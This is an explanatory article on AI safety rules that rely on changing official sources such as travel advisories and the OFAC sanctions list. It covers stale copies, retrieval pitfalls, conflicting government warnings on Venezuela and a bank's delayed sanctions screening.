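# AI Safety Rules That Depend on Changing Official Sources

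## What it means for a safety rule to point to an outside source

Most rules that companies give the AI systems they deploy are complete as written, such as a rule against writing malware. Others forbid whatever an official list, notice or guideline currently warns against, and someone outside the company writes and changes that document. For example, a payment assistant may have to turn away people on a sanctions list, and a health assistant may have to follow a national vaccine schedule. The document is the rule's outside source, and the agency, court, medical society or government that publishes it is the issuing body.

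An AI booking assistant on a travel company's website might have a rule against selling flights and tours to places under a government's highest travel warning. In the United States, that warning is Level 4, "Do not travel", the top of a four-step scale that the State Department applies to every country.

### The four parts of the rule

The rule has four parts, and each can fail while the other three work. The source is the government's list of warnings. The copy is the version of that list that the assistant holds or consults. The test compares the customer's request with the entries in the copy. The action is what the assistant does if the test finds a match, which here is to refuse the sale.

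A source can be accurate but unsuitable for a rule's purpose. The U.S. State Department's *Travel Advisories* cover threats only as they affect U.S. citizens, nationals and legal residents. If a company applies them to a Ugandan customer flying home to see her parents, it is using a current list meant for other travelers. A saved copy of the list can also go out of date. If a country moves to the top warning level in May, an assistant with an April copy keeps selling tours there.

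This test is easy to overlook because comparing a destination with a list of countries is harder than it looks. The U.S. State Department may give an area inside a country a different level from the country as a whole. In March 2026 it lowered Venezuela to Level 3 but still told travelers to stay out of a strip along the Colombian border and all or part of six states, according to OSAC's *Travel Advisory March 19, 2026* (2026), a notice from the department's security bureau. A test that checks only country names would allow a hotel in San Cristóbal, the capital of one of those states. Spelling can also cause errors. The department lists "Burma (Myanmar)", so a search for an entry that reads exactly "Myanmar" finds nothing.

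Suppose the rule's action is to block all changes to a booking once the assistant finds a match. The assistant would then treat a customer who is already in the country and wants an earlier flight out the same way as someone planning a holiday there. It would refuse the change and leave the customer in the danger the rule was meant to protect people from.

Different people usually look after these parts. The issuing body changes the source when it sees fit, the company's engineers maintain the copy and the test, and whoever wrote the rule chose the action. When the assistant sells a trip that it should have refused, updating the list may not help, because the fault may be in the test, for example if it mistakenly treats a state as a country.

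### Frozen and live references

Lawmakers faced this problem long before software companies did, because statutes and regulations often borrow from other texts. They can use a frozen reference, which adopts the source as it stood on a stated date ("places at Level 4 on January 1, 2026"), or a live reference, which adopts whatever the source contains at the time of use ("places at Level 4 on the day of booking").

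US federal agencies work with frozen references. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits an incorporation to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved and excludes future revisions. Its online version, the eCFR, also requires the agency to state the title, date and edition of what it incorporates. An Illinois General Assembly clause, *Incorporation By Reference*, likewise adopts federal and professional standards as of a specified date, with no later additions. Section 22003 of the California Government Code is a clear example of a live reference. Where that part of the code mentions a federal law, it means the law with all amendments "now or hereafter made".

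Many texts don't specify whether a reference is live, meaning it follows later changes to the source, or frozen at one version, so somebody has to guess. Hartnett (2025) describes how courts handle this in statutes: they read a general reference to other law as live and a reference to a specific law as frozen. AI systems have no such settled convention. A company that writes "follow the State Department's travel warnings" into its assistant's rules has probably not considered which kind of reference it wants, so whether the assistant uses current warnings or old ones will depend on where it gets its copy.

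The main risk of a frozen reference is that it goes out of date. It can stay that way for years because nothing breaks when it happens. Bremer (2013) devotes a whole part of *Incorporation by Reference* to the difficulty federal agencies have keeping such references current.

A live reference keeps a rule current but gives the issuing body control over it. If the government moved forty countries to its top level tomorrow, for good reasons or for diplomatic ones, the booking assistant would stop selling trips to all forty without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Rossi, in *Dynamic Incorporation of Federal Law*, reports that many state courts share this concern and forbid their legislatures to adopt future federal law in advance, on the ground that a legislature may not give away its power to make law. Larkin (2015), in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, examines the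 same question for the Lacey Act, a US wildlife statute under which a violation of another country's law can become an American offense. A travel company faces no such constitutional limit and may be quite happy to let the State Department decide, but it should at least know that it has handed over the decision.

### Where the system keeps its copy

A safety rule can refer to an outside list, but its wording does not give the assistant the current version. An AI system can hold its copy of the list in its trained weights, in its written instructions, or in a document that it looks up when a request arrives.

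A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That knowledge has a cutoff, a date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Developers rarely move this date for an existing model because, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains, further training of a large model is often impractical and can damage what the model learned before. If the booking assistant relies on its weights, a rule worded as live therefore works as a frozen one, fixed at a date that nobody at the travel company chose.

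The company may not even know its model's training cutoff. Developers publish cutoffs, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found them unreliable. The real cutoff can fall a few months after the stated one, and asking the model doesn't reliably reveal it. When asked, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the official date and denied knowledge of later events. The release date gives an upper limit, but it doesn't show whether the training data included a particular change to a list.

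A model may also fail to use a change that its training data did include. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which moved thousands of places into a new province. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. When the question mentioned the reorganization, 20 models could name the new province at least half the time. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a month and year to the question brought six of the 20 to 100%, which shows that they had the information.

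Some of this has an innocent explanation, since a question that names an abolished district could be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their post-reform names, without mentioning any district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then mostly put the new province first, so the explanation seems to hold for them. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. Results from one reform in one country cannot establish how large the effect is for travel warnings, but they are a good reason to test an assistant with an ordinary booking request that never mentions the change, rather than by asking whether it has heard of the change.

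The second place for the copy is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. Editing the prompt takes minutes, and the next conversation uses the new version. But somebody has to edit it every time the source changes, and until they do, the model is given the old version. The model may also make less use of the text than its author expects. When Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt of 12 models running without step-by-step reasoning, ten of them still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of answers. Putting the date in the question generally worked better. They tested a date, not a list of countries, so the result is most relevant to instructions such as "this list expires on June 30", which a model can apply only by comparing that date with today's.

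The third option is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a request arrives and gives them to the model to read. Updating the copy then means updating the collection the system searches, or letting the system open the issuing body's own page. Retrieval comes closest to a true live reference and is the usual remedy for outdated knowledge in the model's weights, but it has weaknesses too.

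The model must first look up the source, but *LLMLagBench* warns that a model with a search tool may not notice that a question depends on the date. The search must then return the right version, and common search methods rank passages by how closely their meaning resembles the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions resemble a customer's question almost equally, so the ranking cannot separate them. Keeping a full history of documents can make this worse, and *ContextNest* (2026) points out that a search over that history may return superseded versions alongside the current one.

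*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests how outdated documents affect a model's answers. It uses 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed, and looks at questions that a model answered correctly without a document. When given one outdated document, two open models got 30% and 37% of these questions wrong. When also instructed to follow the document, they got 66% and 75% wrong. Stronger models are affected too. GPT-5.5 got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong with a single outdated document, after answering them all correctly without one. A safety rule that points to an outside source amounts to an instruction to trust that source over the model's own knowledge, which is good advice only while the source is current.

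Ahmed and colleagues also showed models the same old document on two dates, one before the guidance changed and one after, and found that the date alone made little difference to the answers. Stating in the prompt when the document stopped applying helped more. One large model switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases, and another did so in 47, or in all 50 when the information was set out as a table. Smaller models gained less. But official lists seldom carry an end date. The State Department prints the date it issued a warning, but the warning has no end date until the next version comes out. Whoever maintains the copy then has to go back and mark the old version as expired.

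### Lists that bind and lists that advise

Some outside sources are legally binding, such as a sanctions list that forbids banks to deal with the people on it. Others only give advice and leave the decision to the reader. Travel warnings are advice, at least for ordinary travelers. The State Department offers "recommended precautions", and an American may generally still visit a Level 4 country.

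A rule can make a nonbinding source binding. When federal agencies incorporate a private technical standard into a regulation, the standard gains the force of law, as the Office of the Federal Register's *Federal Register Document Drafting Handbook* explains. Institutions do the same on a smaller scale. When the State Department raised its travel advisory for Uganda to Level 4 during the Ebola outbreak of May 2026, WashU, a university in St. Louis, added the country to its own list of suspended destinations but let people petition for an exception (WashU, 2026). The booking assistant's rule also makes a warning binding, but it has no petition process. Officials may word a warning more broadly than a ban because they expect adults to weigh it for themselves, so a rule that enforces the warning may restrict more than those officials would have chosen to ban.

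### What an old copy gets wrong

Staleness is the difference between a copy and the current source, regardless of the copy's age. A year-old copy is not stale if the list hasn't changed, but a copy made this morning is stale if the issuing body changed the list at noon. The system can tell a copy's age from its date stamp, if it has one. The eCFR, for example, shows the date to which its text is current and carries a notice that it is not the official legal edition. To measure staleness, the system has to compare the copy with the current source.

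A system cannot check the official source at every moment, so a rule may set a freshness limit, the greatest age at which the system may still use a copy. The issuing body's review schedule is a poor guide for setting this limit. The State Department reviews its two highest levels of travel warnings at least every six months and its two lowest at least every twelve, but it also changes a warning whenever conditions change substantially, and these changes matter most to someone about to travel.

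Sooner or later, the copy will be past its limit when the source is unavailable. A rule that fails open then allows the action, so the assistant sells the trip, while a rule that fails closed blocks the sale.

An old copy can be too permissive, because it lacks the newest warnings, and also too strict, because it keeps warnings that the issuing body has withdrawn. A copy of the American list from January 2026 had Uganda at Level 3 and Venezuela at Level 4. OSAC's *Travel Advisory* (2025) recorded a December review of the Venezuela advisory with no edits. By June, Uganda was at Level 4 and Venezuela at Level 3. An assistant still using the January copy would have sold a tour of Uganda during an Ebola outbreak and refused a flight to Caracas that the rule no longer forbade. Extra caution cannot repair both errors. If a company adds new warnings promptly but removes old ones late, its assistant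 will miss fewer dangers but refuse more and more trips for reasons that no longer exist.

Anyone writing a safety rule that relies on an official source, whether for travel, sanctions or vaccines, has to decide how old the system's copy of that source can be before the system must stop relying on it. They also have to decide what the system should do when two official sources disagree, and which body is entitled to decide, especially when the one named in the rule has changed its position for reasons that others in the field reject.

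## Travel warnings that differ between governments

Governments publish their own travel warnings and often grade the same place differently, so a travel company with customers from several countries can choose among several official lists. The United States, Britain, Australia and Canada have similar systems, yet for much of 2026 they disagreed about whether their citizens should go to Venezuela.

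### How the four governments grade a destination

The American, Australian and Canadian travel advice scales each have four levels. All three governments advise normal precautions at the lowest level and advise against travel at the highest, but their wording varies more at the third. The U.S. State Department uses "Reconsider travel", and Smartraveller, the Australian government's travel advice site, uses "Reconsider your need to travel". The Government of Canada's *Travel Advice and Advisories* uses "Avoid non-essential travel". The American scale also uses letters to show the reasons for a level, such as C for crime, K for kidnapping and D for wrongful detention.

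Britain's foreign ministry, the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), uses two set phrases rather than numbered levels. It can advise against "all but essential travel" or "all travel" to a whole country or part of one. According to *About Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office travel advice*, it does so only when it thinks the risk to British nationals is unacceptably high. Travelers decide for themselves whether a trip is essential, and urgent family business may count.

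These scales don't correspond exactly, though the two British warnings roughly match the top two levels elsewhere. A rule against selling trips "where the government advises against travel" would therefore cover Britain's milder warning and Canada's Level 3, which Canada classes as a formal advisory. Whether it would cover the American "Reconsider travel" is unclear. The baselines also differ, since Australia's Smartraveller compares a Level 1 destination with a large Australian city, while Canada compares one with conditions in Canada.

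Of the four, only the State Department publishes fixed review intervals. The FCDO reviews its advice constantly and may update a page several times a day in a crisis, and Canada monitors conditions around the clock. Australia also keeps every advisory under review, but cautions that an advisory is not out of date just because it hasn't been updated for several months. A rule that rejected advisories based on days since the last update would discard Australian warnings that are still current.

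Canadian dates can mislead in the other direction, because some updates only improve the wording. In the Government of Canada's *Travel advice and advisories by destination*, as it stood on July 20, 2026, more than 40 destinations, including Afghanistan, Venezuela and Zambia, had last changed within about a second of each other on July 8, which looks like a bulk edit. Venezuela's page got a new date on October 13 when an update added information on El Niño. An assistant can learn from a page's date when the text last changed, but not necessarily when officials last considered the warning.

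The four lists are also not independent. Australia draws on information from the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand governments, so when all four lists agree, an assistant has fewer than four independent assessments.

### Four warnings for Venezuela

At the start of 2026 the United States had all of Venezuela at Level 4, while Britain kept its strongest warning for certain areas, such as a strip along the Colombian border. On January 3 American forces attacked sites in and around Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. At 12:29 that day, the FCDO changed its *Venezuela* (2026) page to advise against all travel. Soon all four governments had Venezuela under their highest warning, according to the Australian trade publication Traveltalk.

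The agreement lasted about two months. On March 3 the FCDO went back to advising against all travel to some regions and all but essential travel to the rest. The U.S. State Department moved to Level 3 on March 19, while Australia and Canada kept their strongest warnings. Four official pages show the split: the State Department's *Venezuela* (2026), the FCDO's *Venezuela*, the Australian page on Smartraveller and the Government of Canada's *Venezuela travel advice* (2026).

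| Issuing body | Grade for most of the country | Areas under the strongest warning | Date of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. State Department | Reconsider travel (Level 3 of 4) | Within 20 miles of the Colombian border; Amazonas, Apure, Guárico and Táchira states; parts of Aragua and Bolívar | June 27, 2026 |
| FCDO | Against all but essential travel | Within 25 miles of the Colombian, Brazilian and Guyanese borders; Amazonas; parts of Bolívar and Delta Amacuro | November 15, 2026 |
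| Smartraveller | Do not travel (Level 4 of 4) | Whole country | June 15, 2026 |
| Government of Canada | Avoid all travel (Level 4 of 4) | Whole country | October 13, 2026 |

The dates differ, but the four overall grades almost certainly applied on June 15. The American level and the British advice had been in place since March, and Canada still listed Venezuela under "Avoid all travel" in July. The boundaries of the British areas may have moved in the meantime. An assistant that compares governments' travel warnings will often face the same difficulty, because its copies of the lists may come from different days.

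The American and British maps also differ in which areas they mark as off limits. The American map includes Guárico state, in the middle of the country, but not Delta Amacuro, in the far east. The British map allows essential travel to Guárico but marks the part of Delta Amacuro south of the Orinoco river as off limits. Applying a rule that follows the stricter government therefore requires comparing the two maps place by place.

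Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences between travelers. Americans and Canadians need a visa before they arrive and risk detention without one, whereas most Australians need none for a tourist visit of under 90 days. The United States resumed embassy operations in Caracas in March and offers limited emergency help there. Canada's embassy has been closed since 2019, and Australia handles cases from its embassy in Colombia. The four governments could agree about crime in Caracas and still give different advice, because their citizens can expect different help there.

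Part of the difference could also be due to neglect. In October the Canadian page still opened its safety section with the January strikes and described the situation as tense. Perhaps Canadian officials had reassessed Venezuela and reached the same view, or perhaps nobody had updated the paragraph, and an assistant cannot tell which from the page alone.

### Diplomacy and the level of a warning

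Governments deny that politics affects their warnings. The FCDO says that its advice sometimes affects international relations, but that it does not let this influence the advice. Smartraveller says its advice is free from diplomatic, political and commercial influence. The State Department assesses risks "without regard to bilateral political or economic considerations", according to The Week's *This is what you should know about State Department travel advisories*.

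The American record on Venezuela gives some reason for doubt. In December 2025, the State Department warned of a high risk of wrongful detention and of torture in detention, and urged every American in the country to leave immediately, in a notice carried by OSAC. In March 2026, it removed the "Wrongful Detention" indicator, lowered the advisory level and updated the details of embassy operations, also in a notice carried by OSAC. Washington was restoring its diplomatic presence in Caracas that same month. In June, Australia still warned that foreigners were at high risk of arbitrary detention. In October, Canada still cited that risk as a reason to stay away, adding that Venezuela had detained dozens of foreign citizens since 2024.

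The American change may still have been correct. After Maduro's capture, the Venezuelan authorities had an obvious reason to leave Americans alone, but Canadians could not count on the same restraint. Britain had also eased its warning 16 days before the United States did, which suggests that Washington's diplomacy was not the only reason for easing the warnings.

Whatever the officials intended in this case, diplomacy is built into the American system. The Secretary of State, who runs the country's foreign policy, determines whether a detention is wrongful, and one factor is whether the foreign government is holding the person to influence American policy. Putting a wrongful detention indicator on a country can protect travelers, but it also accuses that country's government and can put pressure on it. Removing the indicator can help repair relations.

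An assistant cannot determine officials' motives, but it can compare the reasons that governments give for their warnings. If one government has stopped listing a danger that two others still list, the assistant should tell the customer about that danger before they pay.

### Insurance and warnings that change

A travel warning does not forbid travel, but going against one can leave a traveler uninsured. Most Australian policies exclude Level 4 countries, and some exclude certain Level 3 countries. In Britain, a policy may not cover a trip that goes against FCDO advice. Avanti Travel Insurance's Covid-era help page, *Can I travel against FCDO advice*, distinguished between the two British warning grades. Customers could buy an extension with some cover for Europe under the milder warning, but Avanti did not allow most travel to countries under the stronger one.

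Whether travel insurance pays often depends on what the government's warning was on a particular day. Canada's government cautions that insurers may limit or deny cover if one of its two highest warnings is already in place when the traveler books. Some Australian policies pay for a cancellation on safety grounds only if the warning level rises after the customer has bought the policy. If the government raises the level on a Tuesday, a traveler who bought such a policy on Monday may be able to claim, but one who bought it on Wednesday probably can't.

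An assistant that knows only today's travel warning cannot tell a customer whether her insurance covers her. It needs the warning that was in force when she bought the policy, when she booked or when she left, depending on the contract. The British government keeps old versions of its advice on the National Archives website, partly because travelers may need them to support a claim. An assistant should use the live list for bookings, but for insurance questions it also needs the past warnings, clearly dated so that it does not confuse them with current ones.

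It is harder to tell whether insurance still applies when the warning level rises while the traveler is already abroad. The traveler did not set out against the new advice, but none of the four governments promises that the insurance continues. The FCDO leaves the decision to the insurer, and Smartraveller tells people bound for Level 2 destinations to check beforehand how a change in advice would affect their policy. An assistant should likewise refer the customer to her insurer rather than guess from the warning level.

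An assistant should also read the full advisory, not just the headline. On January 3 the FCDO advised against all travel to Venezuela and told British nationals already there to shelter in place. An assistant that saw only the advice against travel might have canceled the hotel room of a customer in Venezuela or pressed her to get to an airport. Customers who have not left yet are in a simpler position, at least with a British package holiday, because the company must refund them if there has been a significant change at the destination since they booked.

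### What AI assistants have got wrong

The attack on Caracas also let journalists test whether chatbots pick up such changes. Hours after the raid, the magazine *Wired* asked several of them about it, and ChatGPT answered that it had not happened. *Wired* attributed the error to that version's training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. The model had almost certainly not been retrained in two days, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that the error came from the decision about when to search. Searching takes time and computing power, and an automated step decides which questions need it.

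That explanation fits what happened, but the evidence for it is a single question repeated once. By January 5, there was also far more about the raid online than in the first hours, which may have made a search more likely or more useful. The companies do not disclose how the decision to search works. Perplexity, whose chatbot also denied the raid, gave *Wired* a different explanation, saying its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used less computing power on it.

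Still, the finding matters for a booking assistant, because its customers give it even less reason to search than someone asking about an invasion, which is plainly news. When a customer asks for three nights in Caracas, a model with old training data may not check for a travel warning. A company can avoid this problem by having ordinary software fetch the warning for every booking, so that the model never has to decide whether to look.

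The software should fetch each travel warning from the issuing government's own page. In January 2026 a travel site published Colhoun (2026), *Canada Warns Citizens to Avoid All Travel to Singapore*, whose opening paragraphs are about Yemen and Venezuela. In July, Canada's own list had Singapore at the lowest warning level. A model that searched the web and relied on the headline would have refused to help with an ordinary trip.

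Visa rules cause similar trouble because they also depend on the traveller's passport. Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, got stuck at a Chilean airport and missed a conference after ChatGPT wrongly told him that he needed no visa, according to *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport*, the OECD's AI-generated summary of press coverage. This single incident shows that such errors can have real consequences, but not how common they are.

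In July 2026, the Australian government's Smartraveller service published a warning about errors by AI tools, including outdated timetables, wrong visa information and recommendations of unsafe destinations. It doesn't count these errors, but it reports a survey of Gen Z travelers on their use of AI. About 30% use it to plan trips abroad, 28% have used it for visas and entry rules, and 27% for safety advice. The survey found that 82% are likely to check AI travel information against other sources, though people may check less often than they intend to.

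### One booking under four policies

Suppose a woman with British and Australian passports lives in Toronto. On June 15, 2026, she asks an American travel company's AI assistant for a flight to Caracas, where her father is in the hospital. The company's rule forbids sales to places under a government's strongest warning, but whoever wrote it forgot to say which government. Australia and Canada apply their strongest warning to Caracas, but the United States and Britain do not.

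Following the strictest warning is simple, and it ensures that the assistant never sells a trip that any of the four governments tells its citizens not to take. But it also lets a single government block a destination, even if that government is slow to update its page or has a quarrel with the destination. Each government the company adds can only increase the number of blocked destinations. O'Connell notes in *Is it safe to go there?* (2026) that about 80% of countries were at the American Level 4 in April 2021. A company using this policy would have stopped selling trips to most countries, whatever the other three governments advised. CBS News later counted only 21 countries at that level.

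Defenders of the strict policy can reply that a wrong sale could get the woman kidnapped, while a wrong refusal only sends her to another website. That argument is fair for a tourist choosing between beaches, but it is much weaker for someone with a sick father, who will probably go anyway and may book with a company that shows her no warnings.

Following the customer's nationality seems more natural, since governments write for their own citizens and help them abroad. For a British customer who lives in Britain it works well. This woman has two nationalities, however, and they give opposite answers: as a Briton she may buy the ticket, and as an Australian she may not. Her home in Canada complicates things further, because a policy she bought there may depend on Canadian advice. (Nationality is no help at all when the disagreement is inside one country, as with the American childhood vaccine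 schedule.)

One reply is to ask which passport she will travel on, which the company needs to know anyway for an international flight. The passport determines her entry requirements and probably which embassy she would contact first. It has little effect on her risk of armed robbery outside the Caracas airport, so it is a poor reason to ignore the Australian warning about crime.

The company could instead follow the government of its own country. Its engineers would maintain one list, and every customer would get the same answer. In this case the assistant would sell the ticket, because the American warning is at Level 3. However, the State Department does not write its warnings for foreign nationals, and this woman has no connection with the United States beyond the website she is using. The best defense of this approach is that the company has obligations of its own, such as the refunds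 that British law requires for package holidays, and may reasonably look to its own government when it decides what to sell. But that does not justify hiding the other warnings from her.

The last policy is to show her all the warnings and let her decide. All four governments leave the decision to the traveler, and the FCDO even lets her judge whether her trip is essential. The company can offer her this choice because travel warnings are advice, unlike sanctions lists, which bind the company by law. Critics will object that a rule that never leads to a refusal is hardly a safety rule. Four warnings on different scales are also tiring to read, and a customer who wants to go can pick the mildest.

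Much of that objection is about presentation, and the assistant can answer it by starting with the warnings that affect her most. It would list Australia's "Do not travel" and Britain's advice against all but essential travel first, because she holds those passports. Canada's "Avoid all travel" would come next, with a note that her insurer may refuse to cover a trip she books while that warning is in place, and the American warning would come last. Each warning would include its date and main reasons, and the assistant would sell the ticket only after she confirmed that she had read them. If she had sent an AI agent to book the flight, the agent would have to stop and ask her first.

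## Sanctions lists and the cost of a late update

Unlike a travel warning, a sanctions list is legally binding on banks. When the U.S. government adds a customer to its main list, an American bank must freeze that customer's money immediately. If the bank keeps processing the customer's payments because its copy of the list is a few hours old, it is breaking the law.

The U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the main American sanctions list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). The list includes thousands of people and organizations, as well as ships and aircraft. OFAC lists some people for what they have done, such as terrorism or drug trafficking, and others because, for example, they hold a post in a certain government or are closely related to someone already on the list.

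### Who must obey the list

According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), the list binds all U.S. citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the United States, and every company incorporated there, including its foreign branches. The sanctions programs on Cuba, Iran and North Korea also cover certain foreign companies that Americans own or control.

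A single transaction can bring a company with no American owners under US sanctions rules. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that non-US companies must comply when a deal involves an American person or American goods, or when the payment is in dollars or passes through the US financial system. A Brazilian company that pays an Indonesian one in dollars may have to follow the US sanctions list. The United States also threatens some foreign companies with "secondary" sanctions for dealings with no American connection, so a company may follow the list even where it has no legal duty to.

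OFAC may fine a company for dealing with a listed person even if the company neither knew nor had reason to know that the person was listed. In January 2025 the maximum fine was $377,700 per violation under the statute behind most sanctions programs. OFAC considers the circumstances, including the quality of the company's checks and how soon after the listing the violation occurred. If a company's AI agent pays a listed person because its copy of the list is outdated, the outdated copy is not a defense, though a well-run updating process may reduce the penalty.

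The law also sets out what to do after a match, and refusing the transaction is often not enough. A company that holds a listed person's money must "block" it by moving it to a separate interest-bearing account in the United States, and must report this to OFAC within ten business days. The money still belongs to the listed person, but nobody may move it without OFAC's permission. If sanctions forbid a transaction in which no blocked person has an interest, as can happen with North Korea, the company rejects it instead. The booking assistant could decline a sale, but a payment agent that declines and sends the money back may be returning funds it was required to block.

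Even a correct match does not always mean that a payment is illegal. OFAC issues general licenses, which allow certain transactions for anyone who meets the conditions, and specific licenses for named applicants. On August 26, 2026, for example, it added names to its list and published a license for winding down dealings with one organization, Autistici Inventati (*Counter Terrorism Designations; Issuance of Counter Terrorism General License*, 2026). An assistant that downloaded the new names but not the license would have stopped payments that the license allowed.

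### Blocked companies that are not on the list

Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company counts as blocked if listed people together own half of it or more, directly or through other companies, even if the company itself isn't on the list. Suppose one listed person owns 30% of a trading company and another owns 25%. Together they own 55%, so Americans must treat the company as if OFAC had listed it.

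A system that compares only the payee's name with the list will miss such a company, even if its copy of the list is current. It also needs ownership records, which can go out of date separately. If the second owner sells 10% of the company to an unlisted buyer, the listed share falls to 45% and the rule no longer covers the company, even though OFAC's list hasn't changed. A sale to a listed buyer can likewise turn a lawful payee into a blocked one without any change to the list. Companies rarely announce such sales to everyone who pays them, so the age of the ownership records may matter more than the age of the list.

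### How changes are published

OFAC has no fixed timetable for updating its sanctions lists. In guidance for insurers, OFAC (2015) estimated that the lists might change a few times a week or only once a month. It publishes each change on its website and e-mails subscribers. OFAC's *Sanctions List Service* offers the full list, a "delta file" containing only the latest changes, and an interface that programs can query automatically.

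TURBOFAC's *OFAC SDN List Data Specification Notice*, from a research service on sanctions law, notes that changes to the list almost always appear online before they reach the Federal Register, the government's official journal. OFAC describes the online list as giving "actual notice" of its actions. A company that waited for the Federal Register version would almost always be late.

One notice can both add and remove entries. On September 17, 2026, OFAC added six people and ten organizations connected with Iran or Cuba and removed Belarusian entries, according to its *Iran-related Designations; Cuba Designations; Belarus-related Designations Removals* (2026). The entries include details that help distinguish a listed person from someone with the same name, such as dates of birth and passport numbers. They also give aliases, including six for one Cuban weapons research center.

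Frozen references are awkward here because OFAC keeps only the current version of its lists. If a contract forbids payments to anyone "on the SDN List as of January 1, 2026", anyone who needs that version and didn't save it must rebuild it from OFAC's *Archive of Changes to the SDN List*, which records additions, edits and removals by year.

### Two weeks at MidFirst Bank

On September 21, 2020, at 12:36 p.m., OFAC added two people to the SDN List under its sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Both had accounts at MidFirst Bank, which learned of the listing 14 days later, according to an OFAC enforcement release (2022).

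MidFirst had hired a vendor to check its customers against the list. Every day, the vendor checked new customers and existing customers who had changed certain details, such as a name or address. It checked everyone else once a month. MidFirst believed the daily check covered all its customers. The bank also ran its own monthly check, but that took place on October 5, the same day the vendor reported the matches.

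By then the bank had processed 34 payments for the two customers. Five of them, totaling $604,000, went through between 2:00 and 5:48 p.m. on the day of the listing. The other 29 came over the next two weeks and totaled $9,879. About 98% of the money had moved within six hours, although $400,000 of it went between accounts that one of the customers held at MidFirst.

OFAC issued a formal finding of violation but no fine. It faulted MidFirst because the bank had reason to know how often the vendor checked, and because leaving the accounts open for two weeks could have helped the customers move assets out of reach. The mitigating factors were the internal transfers, the bank's cooperation and the fact that nearly all the money had moved within hours of the listing. MidFirst then began rechecking all its customers whenever the list changed, and the vendor began running its full check more often.

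The case shows that a company should know what its vendor does. The times in the release also suggest that the daily check MidFirst thought it had would probably have failed too. The first payment came 84 minutes after the listing, and a daily check run at a time chosen without knowledge of OFAC's plans has about a 6% chance of falling within those 84 minutes. An overnight check would have stopped most or all of the 29 later payments but none of the first five, so it could have blocked up to 85% of the payments but less than 2% of the money.

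### The arithmetic of delay

If a system refreshes its copy every *T* hours and a change is equally likely to come at any moment between refreshes, the change goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average and almost *T* hours at worst. With a monthly check like MidFirst's, a new listing goes unnoticed for 15 days on average and up to 30. MidFirst's 14-day delay was close to the average.

The expected number of payments that wrongly go through in a year is *N* × *r* × *T*/2, where *N* is the number of listings a year that affect the company's customers and *r* is each affected customer's rate of payments. The table uses invented figures, with 20 such listings a year and three payments a day per customer.

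| Time between refreshes | Average delay | Longest delay | Payments missed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 900 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 210 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 30 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | About 1 |

Delays also add up when a company gets the list through a vendor. If the vendor refreshes its copy once a day and the company downloads that copy once a day, a change takes a day on average to reach the company, and nearly two days at worst. The company may still honestly describe its data as "updated daily". It should ask when each change appeared on OFAC's website and compare that with when its own system began to use the change.

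The formula assumes that customers make payments at a steady rate. The MidFirst customers did not, and there is reason to expect the same elsewhere, because people who learn they are on a sanctions list have a strong motive to move their money before their bank finds out. The harm is then greatest in the first hours, and a monthly average understates it. Where money is at stake, a freshness limit should depend on how fast a customer can empty an account. In the MidFirst case, an hourly refresh would have been quick enough if the bank had finished checking its customers within another 24 minutes.

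The other assumption, that changes come at random times, can also mislead. OFAC added the MidFirst customers just after noon. A system that refreshes at 2 a.m. would have picked up the change more than 13 hours later, and it would be just as late for every other change made at midday. Software can avoid this delay by requesting the delta file every few minutes, and a payment agent can also request it immediately before each payment.

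### Late removals

When OFAC takes a name off the list, the same delay means that the bank keeps freezing money its owner is free to spend. Companies have less reason to hurry with removals. OFAC's introduction describes penalties for dealing with listed people but none for being slow to release the money of someone who has been removed.

In July 2026 OFAC removed 84 people and organizations from its sanctions lists in one day, as announced in U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. Some of the people had died and some of the organizations no longer existed. OFAC had first sanctioned some of them more than 20 years earlier, and some old entries contained too little information for banks to use properly. Late removals also hurt people who were never sanctioned, because banks can keep stopping payments to anyone who shares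 the name of a dead man listed without a date of birth.

In the same update, OFAC found 18 sets of duplicates, in which it had listed the same person or property more than once by mistake, and deleted the extra entries. A program that treats every deletion as a release could unfreeze the account of someone still listed under the remaining entry. The safe procedure is to apply all the changes and then compare each customer with the complete new list. Ownership also needs rechecking, since a company may stay blocked because of its other owners after one is removed from the list.

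Even a current copy of the list can be behind the law, as the case of Francesca Albanese shows. Albanese is an Italian lawyer who reports to the United Nations on human rights in the Palestinian territories. The United States sanctioned her in July 2025, accusing her of pressing the International Criminal Court to prosecute Americans and Israelis. Her family sued in February 2026, and their filings described frozen accounts and a halt to her health insurance, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks sanctions against UN expert on Palestine* (2026). As a US citizen, her daughter must comply with the sanctions and could face prosecution for ordinary dealings with her mother.

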